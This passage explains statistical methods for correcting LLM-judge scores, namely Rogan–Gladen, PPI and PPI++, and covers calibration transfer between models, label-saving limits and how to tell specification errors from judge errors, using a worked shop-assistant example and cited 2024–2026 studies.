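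*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for when labels are scarce. It estimates the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as having a tenth more labels. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

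### What each correction assumes

PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen but requires the stronger assumption that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled and unlabelled answers. Researchers usually ensure this by choosing which answers to label at random. Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

Suppose the shop updates its assistant, keeps its old labels, and finds that the judge now passes 85% of answers. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct new rate, 0.45 / 0.55 = 81.8%. PPI subtracts the old average error and gives 77.7%, about four points too low. The judge's average error has fallen from 7.3 points to 3.2 because there are fewer wrong answers for it to pass by mistake, but the old labels don't reflect this change. PPI++ with the old weight is further off, at 76.0%.

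The need for random sampling also rules out some labels that the shop may already have. If staff review only the answers that split a jury, the judge's error rate on those answers will be unusually high. Methods for labels chosen this way exist but are recent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), for example, extends PPI to rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

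The labels must also be separate from those used to improve the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informally changing the prompt after looking at disagreements makes the judge look better on those items than it is on new ones. The correction then underestimates the judge's error.

Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems. At a kappa of 0.81, tests on a biased judge's raw pass-or-fail verdicts found a significant difference about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. A judge can agree with people on most items and still slightly favour one system, and a large number of verdicts makes that small bias statistically significant.

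### One calibration for two models

Labelling answers from every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when this is safe. The analysis relies on Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the gold labels.

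J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low J magnifies every error in the numerator. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. A low J affects PPI++ less because its weight λ shrinks towards zero along with J, leaving an estimate based mostly on the gold labels.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each have a true pass rate of 60%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers mention the returns policy and sound better supported.

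| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Raw pass rate | 61% | 73% |
| Corrected with its own calibration | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected with A's calibration | 60% | 74.1% |
| Corrected with B's calibration | 38.2% | 60% |

Using A's calibration for both models gives B a false lead of 14 points, compared with 12 in the raw scores. Using B's calibration for both gives B a false lead of 22 points. With a shared calibration, the corrected difference between two models is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can only enlarge it.

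Fiedler gives a formula for the error in a single score. If q₁′, q₀′ and J′ are the values borrowed from another model,

bias = [θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J′.

For B this is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.85, or 14.1 points. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem, because with labels from another model it is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Fiedler also ran simulations in which the true gap between two models was five points. The bias from a shared calibration grew with the difference in J between the models. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected estimate of the gap was further from the truth than the raw estimate, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With labels from both models, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time.

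The recommended check is to report J for each model and the difference, ΔJ, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration. Measuring ΔJ requires labeled outputs from both models, so sharing a calibration saves no labels on the first comparison. It can save labels later if the judge's error rates prove stable.

### A comparison that changed sign

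Fiedler tested the corrections on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key shows each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. One third of the questions served as the calibration set.

In biology, Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points. The table gives each method's estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets:

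| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

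The raw verdicts ranked the weaker model higher. The shared correction roughly doubled or tripled that error, and its interval still excluded the true value. The J values were a clear warning sign. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ was far from zero.

PPI++ gave the right winner but made the lead about three times too large. An unlucky split of the questions may be part of the reason, since every estimate used the same calibration set. Qwen's score supports this explanation, because even with Qwen's own calibration, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of its accuracy with Mistral Large as judge was 57.7%, while its true accuracy was 71.8%.

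Some of the judges' apparent errors may also come from the specification. The judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the gold label recorded whether the final answer matched the key. A response with bad reasoning but the right letter should therefore fail under the prompt and pass under the gold label. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers (a sensitivity of 0.746 for each) but no more than 2.5% of Qwen's. The identical sensitivity of two different judges on Gemma 3 suggests a shared cause, such as reasoning that was too brief to support the answer.

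The shared correction can be wrong even when the diagnostics look good, as it was on the mathematics questions. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. Gemma 3 was actually ahead of the other model by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ put it behind by less than a point, and its intervals included the true difference. An interval for ΔJ that includes zero may only mean that the calibration set was too small to detect a difference that matters.

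### How many labels a judge can save

The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 labels for each system, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.375, so its 10,000 verdicts make 300 labels as informative as about 470. At the previous section's prices, the verdicts cost about $33, while another 170 labels would take staff almost six hours and cost about $230. The judge is worth using, but it falls far short of replacing the staff.

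Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on this kind of saving. If the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the graded model succeeds at its task, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge's verdicts, however many there are, can then at most double the effective number of gold labels. Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so the model's failures are hard to distinguish from the judge's errors.

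Savings were usually smaller than this in their tests on MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the bound applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. It also means a judge becomes less useful as the graded model improves. If the shop's assistant rose from 73% to 95% correct and the judge stayed the same, the maximum saving would fall from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.25.

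High agreement between the judge and the gold labels doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed. In the first section's example, the two would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone, and a judge that matched the labels only by chance wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four. This could well apply to the shop, because a judge with the returns policy in its prompt only needs to compare two numbers, while the assistant has to find the right rule and explain it.

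### What the gold labels leave in the score

Every method in this section moves the score towards the gold labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the truth, and they leave disagreement among annotators to future work. If the annotators followed a faulty criterion, the corrected score contains the same fault.

Suppose the shop still uses its original criterion, which requires an answer to give "30 days". Assistant A always states the number of days. Assistant B does too, except in a fifth of its answers, where it instead gives the last date the customer can return the item, always correctly. Both assistants give customers correct information 80% of the time. Staff who apply the criterion as written will pass 80% of A's answers and 60% of B's.

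If the judge reads the criterion the same way, its J will be high for both assistants and ΔJ will be close to zero. With separate calibrations and a proper random sample, Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ will both give A a lead of about 20 points. Labelling more answers under the same criterion would only narrow the interval around a difference customers would never notice.

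## Whether an error belongs to the specification or to the judge

The false 20-point lead comes from a fault in the criterion, so it would remain even if the shop replaced its judge, corrected its scores and labeled thousands more answers. If the criterion were sound and the judge misread it, rewriting the criterion might not help either. The premises of the argument for telling these cases apart are that an evaluator can state a specification without naming a judge, and that changing one while keeping the other fixed isolates the effect of the change. If both premises hold, each error belongs to either the specification or the judge.

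Much of the advice on rubrics assumes that the specification is independent of the judge. Chen and colleagues define a rubric partly by whether different evaluators can apply it and get the same results. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a judge, so that the judge's abilities don't determine the goal.

Researchers disagree about whether an unstable verdict reflects a flaw in the rubric or in the judge. When a verdict changes on a repeat run or after a rewording, Roy and colleagues and Hasanbeig and colleagues treat the change as a flaw in the rubric. Norman and colleagues treat variation between repeat runs as a weakness of the judge, and *JudgeSense* does the same for rewording. The change alone can't show which interpretation is right.

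### Criteria that the judge has to complete

One objection is that a vague criterion has no fixed meaning until somebody interprets it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had several judges rate the safety of the same answers on six questions. In one category of misuse, Claude Haiku marked most answers as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Command-A was more generous than the other judges about whether answers contained enough warnings. Neither judge clearly broke a rule, because "safe" and "enough" can each be read in more than one way.

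The criterion "enough warnings" doesn't specify how many warnings are needed or what they should be about, and a person can notice this before choosing any judge. Judges expose the omission when they interpret the criterion differently, but the criterion's author made the omission and can correct it.

People who write a specification can't anticipate every question about it. If the shop requires a link to the returns page, someone will eventually ask whether a broken link counts. Because of criteria drift, some of these questions arise only when people read real answers. A specification can therefore be independent of the judge for the answers its writers considered and still depend on the judge for unexpected ones.

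In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed 600 times, and Gemini passed the output in 452 of those cases. Random errors by equally strict judges would have split about evenly, so Gemini probably needed less evidence to pass an output. But without gold labels, nobody can tell whether Gemini was too lenient, Claude was too strict, or the criteria didn't specify how much evidence was enough.

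### A crossed design

A crossed design grades the same answers with every combination of criterion and judge. Suppose two judges grade 100 of the shop's answers, first on whether each answer is helpful and then on whether it names the returns form or links to the returns page. These are their pass rates:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
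| Precise criterion | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

Both rows use the same answers and judges, so unless chance variation between runs is large, the new criterion must have caused the gap to fall by 23 points. The word "helpful" left a decision to the judges, and A made it more generously than B. If the gap had stayed at 25 points, the shop would have had more reason to suspect the judges.

The new criterion lowered judge A's pass rate by 18 points and raised judge B's by 5. Reporting only the average effect of −6.5 points would hide that the two rates moved in opposite directions.

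The result is evidence against the vague criterion, but it doesn't prove that the precise one is valid. If the shop had asked whether each answer contained at least three sentences, the judges might have agreed even more closely while measuring nothing that matters to customers. The drop from 80% to 62% also doesn't prove that A had been too lenient, because answers that help in some other way may fail the new criterion.

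Similar pass rates don't guarantee similar verdicts. Two judges that pass 62 and 60 of the same 100 answers could disagree about as many as 78 of them, while two that pass 80 and 55 could disagree about at most 65. The shop should therefore compare the verdicts answer by answer, then check them against labels from staff who know what customers need.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, carried out a larger experiment of this kind. They split rubrics into clauses and found the ones on which five judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those clauses after reading the judges' explanations, but without seeing any human labels. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. These are the results on SummEval, the set of news summaries:

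| Rubric | Agreement between judges (α) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the contested clauses increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with the experts. The model that rewrote the clauses could identify when one had two readings, but it had no information about which reading the experts had used. It also belonged to the same family as three of the judges, which may have made those judges more likely to interpret its wording the same way.

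On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met Han and Kim's preset standard for improvement. In one of them, HealthBench, the rewritten criteria affected only 15% of the items. Han and Kim suggest that teams use disagreement to find unclear clauses, then consult a few human labels or the original annotators' instructions to settle what those clauses should mean.

Testing only some combinations of rubric and judge can hide an interaction between the two. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support chatbots, compared a 1-to-10 rubric with strict yes-or-no criteria and found that the winning model depended partly on the rubric. Under the 1-to-10 rubric, a second judge gave lower scores but ranked the three models in the same order. *EMPATH* didn't use the second judge with the yes-or-no criteria, so the results don't show whether the two judges would agree on the ranking there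 too.

### Gold labels with more than one reasonable answer

Assigning an error to the specification or the judge also requires knowing the right verdict, and gold labels already depend on somebody's interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items that competent people can reasonably rate differently. A later version is titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, after this condition.

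Human ratings can vary for three reasons. People may interpret the item differently, make careless mistakes, or consider several ratings reasonable but have to choose one. The last is a forced-choice effect. Instead of requiring a single rating, an evaluation can ask for a response set, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

Suppose the shop's staff rate the politeness of "30 days. Bring the receipt." For 20% of them only a pass is reasonable, for another 20% only a fail, and for the remaining 60% both are. If staff in the last group choose a pass with probability *f*, and nobody makes careless mistakes, the share of passes is

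P(pass) = 0.20 + 0.60*f*.

The share is 74% if staff usually give the benefit of the doubt (say, *f* = 0.9) and 26% if they usually don't (say, *f* = 0.1). The majority label changes from pass to fail even though both groups interpret the specification identically. A judge that treats both verdicts as reasonable would be scored as right against one group's labels and wrong against the other's.

The distinction between specification errors and judge errors can affect which judge an evaluator chooses. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate whether online comments were toxic. In the early version of their paper, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

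A weaker form of the argument for separation still holds. The judge has made an error only if its verdict falls outside every reasonable reading of the criterion, as a pass for "60 days" does. If both verdicts are reasonable, the shop can leave the criterion open, if it is content with either result, or choose one reading and write it down. Asking more annotators would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't settle what the shop wants.

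People may also share an understanding that the rubric doesn't state. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), the same five judges and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Disagreement among the people can't fully explain the drop, because these percentages are relative to how much the people agreed. The judges may lack some cultural knowledge, or the rubrics may leave out something the people took for granted. Adding the missing knowledge to the rubric and grading again would help distinguish these explanations.

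### Judges that misapply a clear criterion

Sometimes a judge misapplies a clear criterion. Han and Kim's preliminary check included a HealthBench criterion under which any response that asked the user for more information should fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked for more information, but then returned "true" for whether the response met the criterion.

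The error seems to be the judge's, because the criterion explicitly said to return "false" if any step failed. Han and Kim instead treat it as ambiguity in how a negated criterion translates into an output. Even if the judge is at fault, the easiest fix may be to rewrite the criterion in positive terms, such as "answers without asking for more information".

In a larger test, the error also seems to belong to the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept 1,000 HealthBench conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

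However, some of the verdicts that did not reverse may be correct. Suppose the original criterion is "recommends seeing a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails both criteria, so a perfect judge would not change its verdict. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers describe only a manual qualitative check of them. The reversal rates are low enough to suggest that the judge often ignored the criterion, but part of the shortfall may come from how the test was specified.

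### Wording that helps one judge and harms another

The third objection is that wording and judge interact, so neither has an effect of its own. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave judges either the rubric that human raters had used or an edited version with three examples and more context. On one essay task, this was the agreement with human ratings of word choice (Kendall's tau), with each criterion in a separate call:

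| Judge | Original rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.547 | 0.507 |

Llama was closer to the human ratings with the original rubric, and GPT-4o was closer with the edited one. The edits also lowered Llama's agreement on two other criteria for that task. Here, we can't say which judge is better without specifying the rubric, or whether the edits help without specifying the judge.

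Across all three essay tasks, examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion. They made little difference when the judges checked whether outputs followed instructions, perhaps because the examples didn't match the questions being scored. Huynh and colleagues also report that complex rubrics lower agreement, but the evidence is weaker because the essay tasks they compared differed in more than rubric complexity. Both judges are also old by now.

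Safety scores can also shift with phrasing. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a judge several versions of its instructions that were meant to be equivalent. In all four conditions, the judge marked more responses as harmful when the instructions described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they described it as a senior evaluator or an expert. The study relied mainly on one judge, so the result may not hold for others. Some of the wording also told the judge to examine responses individually or use detailed rubrics, which may be a real request for more care.

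Because the rubric and the judge interact, the blame for errors can't be divided between them in percentages. Asking how much of GPT-4o's 0.554 comes from the rubric is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The shop can still decide whether a particular verdict follows from the criterion. Because of the interaction, though, it should test a rubric with the judge it plans to use, and test it again if either one changes.

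### Replacing only the judge

The judge-replacement experiments by Yang and colleagues come close to the ideal of changing one thing at a time. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the largest had different effects on different datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 |
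| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 |

The two decreases may be due to chance. Of the 18 single-step upgrades in the study, only two produced a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were upgrades from the 1.7B to the 4B model, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. None of the nine upgrades between MiniMax releases produced a clear gain.

Yang and colleagues call the difficulty of explaining such changes evaluator-replacement ambiguity. A new judge may be more capable, have different biases, fail on different items, or produce replies that the scoring program parses differently. Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the old judge misapplied its instructions. If those instructions were vague, the new judge may just be better at inferring what the annotators meant.

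In their debate experiment, two judges discussed each verdict, and pairing the weakest judge with a strong one raised accuracy by up to 31.7 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But when the scoring program could not read a judge's opening reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. Some of the gain may come from replacing unreadable replies with readable ones. The program didn't save the replies or record which ones it had failed to read, so nobody can tell how much of the gain this explains.

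### What the judge is shown

The evidence given to the judge is a third source of error. Hasanbeig and colleagues found this by grading 242 GPT-6 Astra workbooks three times in each of two forms. A spreadsheet file normally stores both a formula and its last calculated result, but the original workbooks had been saved without the results. For the second form, Excel recalculated the results. The formulas, rubrics and judge were the same in both forms.

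With RubricCraft's final rubrics, verdicts changed between runs for 16.5% of workbooks when the calculated values were missing and 9.1% after recalculation. The rubrics also passed 43–52% of the wrong workbooks, depending on the run, when the values were missing and about 32% after recalculation. The judge usually noticed that values were missing. In some runs it worked them out from the formulas, and in others it relied on old values from the original workbook. On one task, the same correct workbook got 1.6 out of 4 in one run and full marks in the other two.

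A repeat test on the first set of files would have shown unstable verdicts. This would suggest a non-checkable criterion under RubricCraft's definitions, but an unreliable judge under Norman and colleagues' protocol. Recalculating the files removed much of the instability without changing the criterion or the judge. Verdicts from the simpler prompt-only rubrics did not become more stable, so the effect of recalculation also depended on the rubric.

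The specification should state what evidence the judge may consult, but a correct specification doesn't guarantee that the judge receives that evidence. Suppose the shop's specification names the returns policy, but a program drops the row for electronics while converting the file. The error is then in neither the specification nor the judge, and the shop has to repair the program.

### A diagnostic sequence

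The shop can investigate a doubtful verdict in five steps. It checks the evidence first, because missing evidence can distort every later test, and consults people last, because their time costs the most.

| Step | If this changes the verdict or reveals a problem | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence and how the program read the judge's reply | Repair the delivery or the reading, then grade again | The cause lies elsewhere |
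| Repeat the same call several times | The case is borderline, the criterion is unclear or the judge is unstable | Chance is an unlikely cause, but the verdict may still be wrong |
| Reword the criterion without changing its meaning | The judge is sensitive to phrasing, or the original wording has two readings | Phrasing is a less likely cause |
| Change the judge and nothing else | The judges differ in ability, strictness or interpretation | They may be right, share a mistake or be following a faulty criterion |
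| Ask people who know the policy | They can assign the error | The verdict stands |

Rewording a criterion has to be kept distinct from clarifying it. "The answer states that electronics have a 30-day return window" rewords the shop's original criterion, but "The answer gives 30 days or the correct last date" is a different criterion, so a changed verdict would be correct.

Suppose the judge fails an answer that gives 14 March as the customer's last day for a return. Staff find that the judge never received the purchase date, so it could not have checked the answer. They add the date, but the answer still fails. It also fails in five repeat runs, with two rewordings and with a second judge.

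The staff then need to ask two separate questions. Does the answer meet the criterion as written, and should a good answer to this customer pass? Here the answers are no and yes, so both judges correctly applied a bad criterion. The possible combinations are:

| | The criterion gives the result the shop wants | The criterion gives the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge follows the criterion** | No error | The specification is at fault |
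| **The judge departs from the criterion** | The judge is at fault | Both are at fault, and the errors cancel |

The last combination is easy to miss because if the judge ignored the words "30 days" and passed the answer, it would give the customer-friendly verdict, and the shop might conclude that both the judge and the criterion worked.

If the staff disagree on whether the answer meets the criterion, its wording needs attention. If they agree on that but disagree on whether the answer should pass, the shop hasn't yet decided what it wants. One verdict can't show how common either problem is, so the staff should repeat the exercise on a random sample.

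### What the reporting cards ask for

Tracing an error later requires a record of what changed. *LLJ Cards* consists of five cards with 45 questions about the context, the criteria, the testing stage, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a single card for each round of development, including rounds that don't lead to a release.

| Subject | *LLJ Cards* | *MERCI Cards* |
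|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the concept means, how the evaluators chose and validated the criteria, and what the criteria miss | The criteria and weights, who wrote them, and which criteria stayed the same since the last round |
| Judge | Model, version, access date, settings, full prompt and the models tested earlier | Model, number of runs, and the spread of scores on each criterion |
| Comparison with people | How the evaluators tested the judge, including its validity and reliability | Agreement among reviewers, and the gap between judge and reviewers on each criterion |
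| Changes | Whether the criteria changed after testing the judge, and why testing stopped | Every change since the last round, with reasons |
| Thresholds | How the final score is calculated | Any overall and per-criterion thresholds for release |

*LLJ Cards* covers more about whether the criteria suit their purpose, and *MERCI Cards* is more useful for locating a problem once scores exist. Komarla and Szymanski applied their card to a system that drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing for use in California courts. A judge scored 30 reports 15 times each on nine criteria, and three experts scored them once.

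The overall averages were close, at 0.92 for the judge and 0.88 for the experts. But the judge gave 0.75 and the experts 0.96 on whether a report stated the limits of its data. The judge gave 1.00 and the experts 0.80 on three criteria about sample size. (The card lists the sample-size gap as −0.20, but these scores make it +0.20.) The card therefore shows differences that largely cancel in the average.

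Comparing the judge's scores with the experts' can't show which were right. Agreement among the experts was very low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.08. Komarla and Szymanski interpret this as ambiguity in the rubric, but acknowledge that poor training, different levels of expertise or real disagreement could also explain it. The reports may also have been too similar in quality, since reliability coefficients fall when there is little variation to detect. Komarla and Szymanski suggest that the spread of the judge's scores can separate an unstable judge from a difficult criterion. But on the criterion about the limits of the data, the judge's scores had a spread of zero and were still 0.21 below the experts'.

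Komarla and Szymanski also note that their card can't show what caused an improvement when the model, the context and the rubric all change in the same round. Regrading saved outputs with one component changed at a time would help, but neither card requires it. Yang and colleagues would add the share of replies that the program could read and the rule for handling those it couldn't.

After changing both its judge and its rubric, the shop could run all four combinations of old and new on its 300 labelled answers for about $12, plus the staff time to relabel the answers for any criterion whose meaning had changed.
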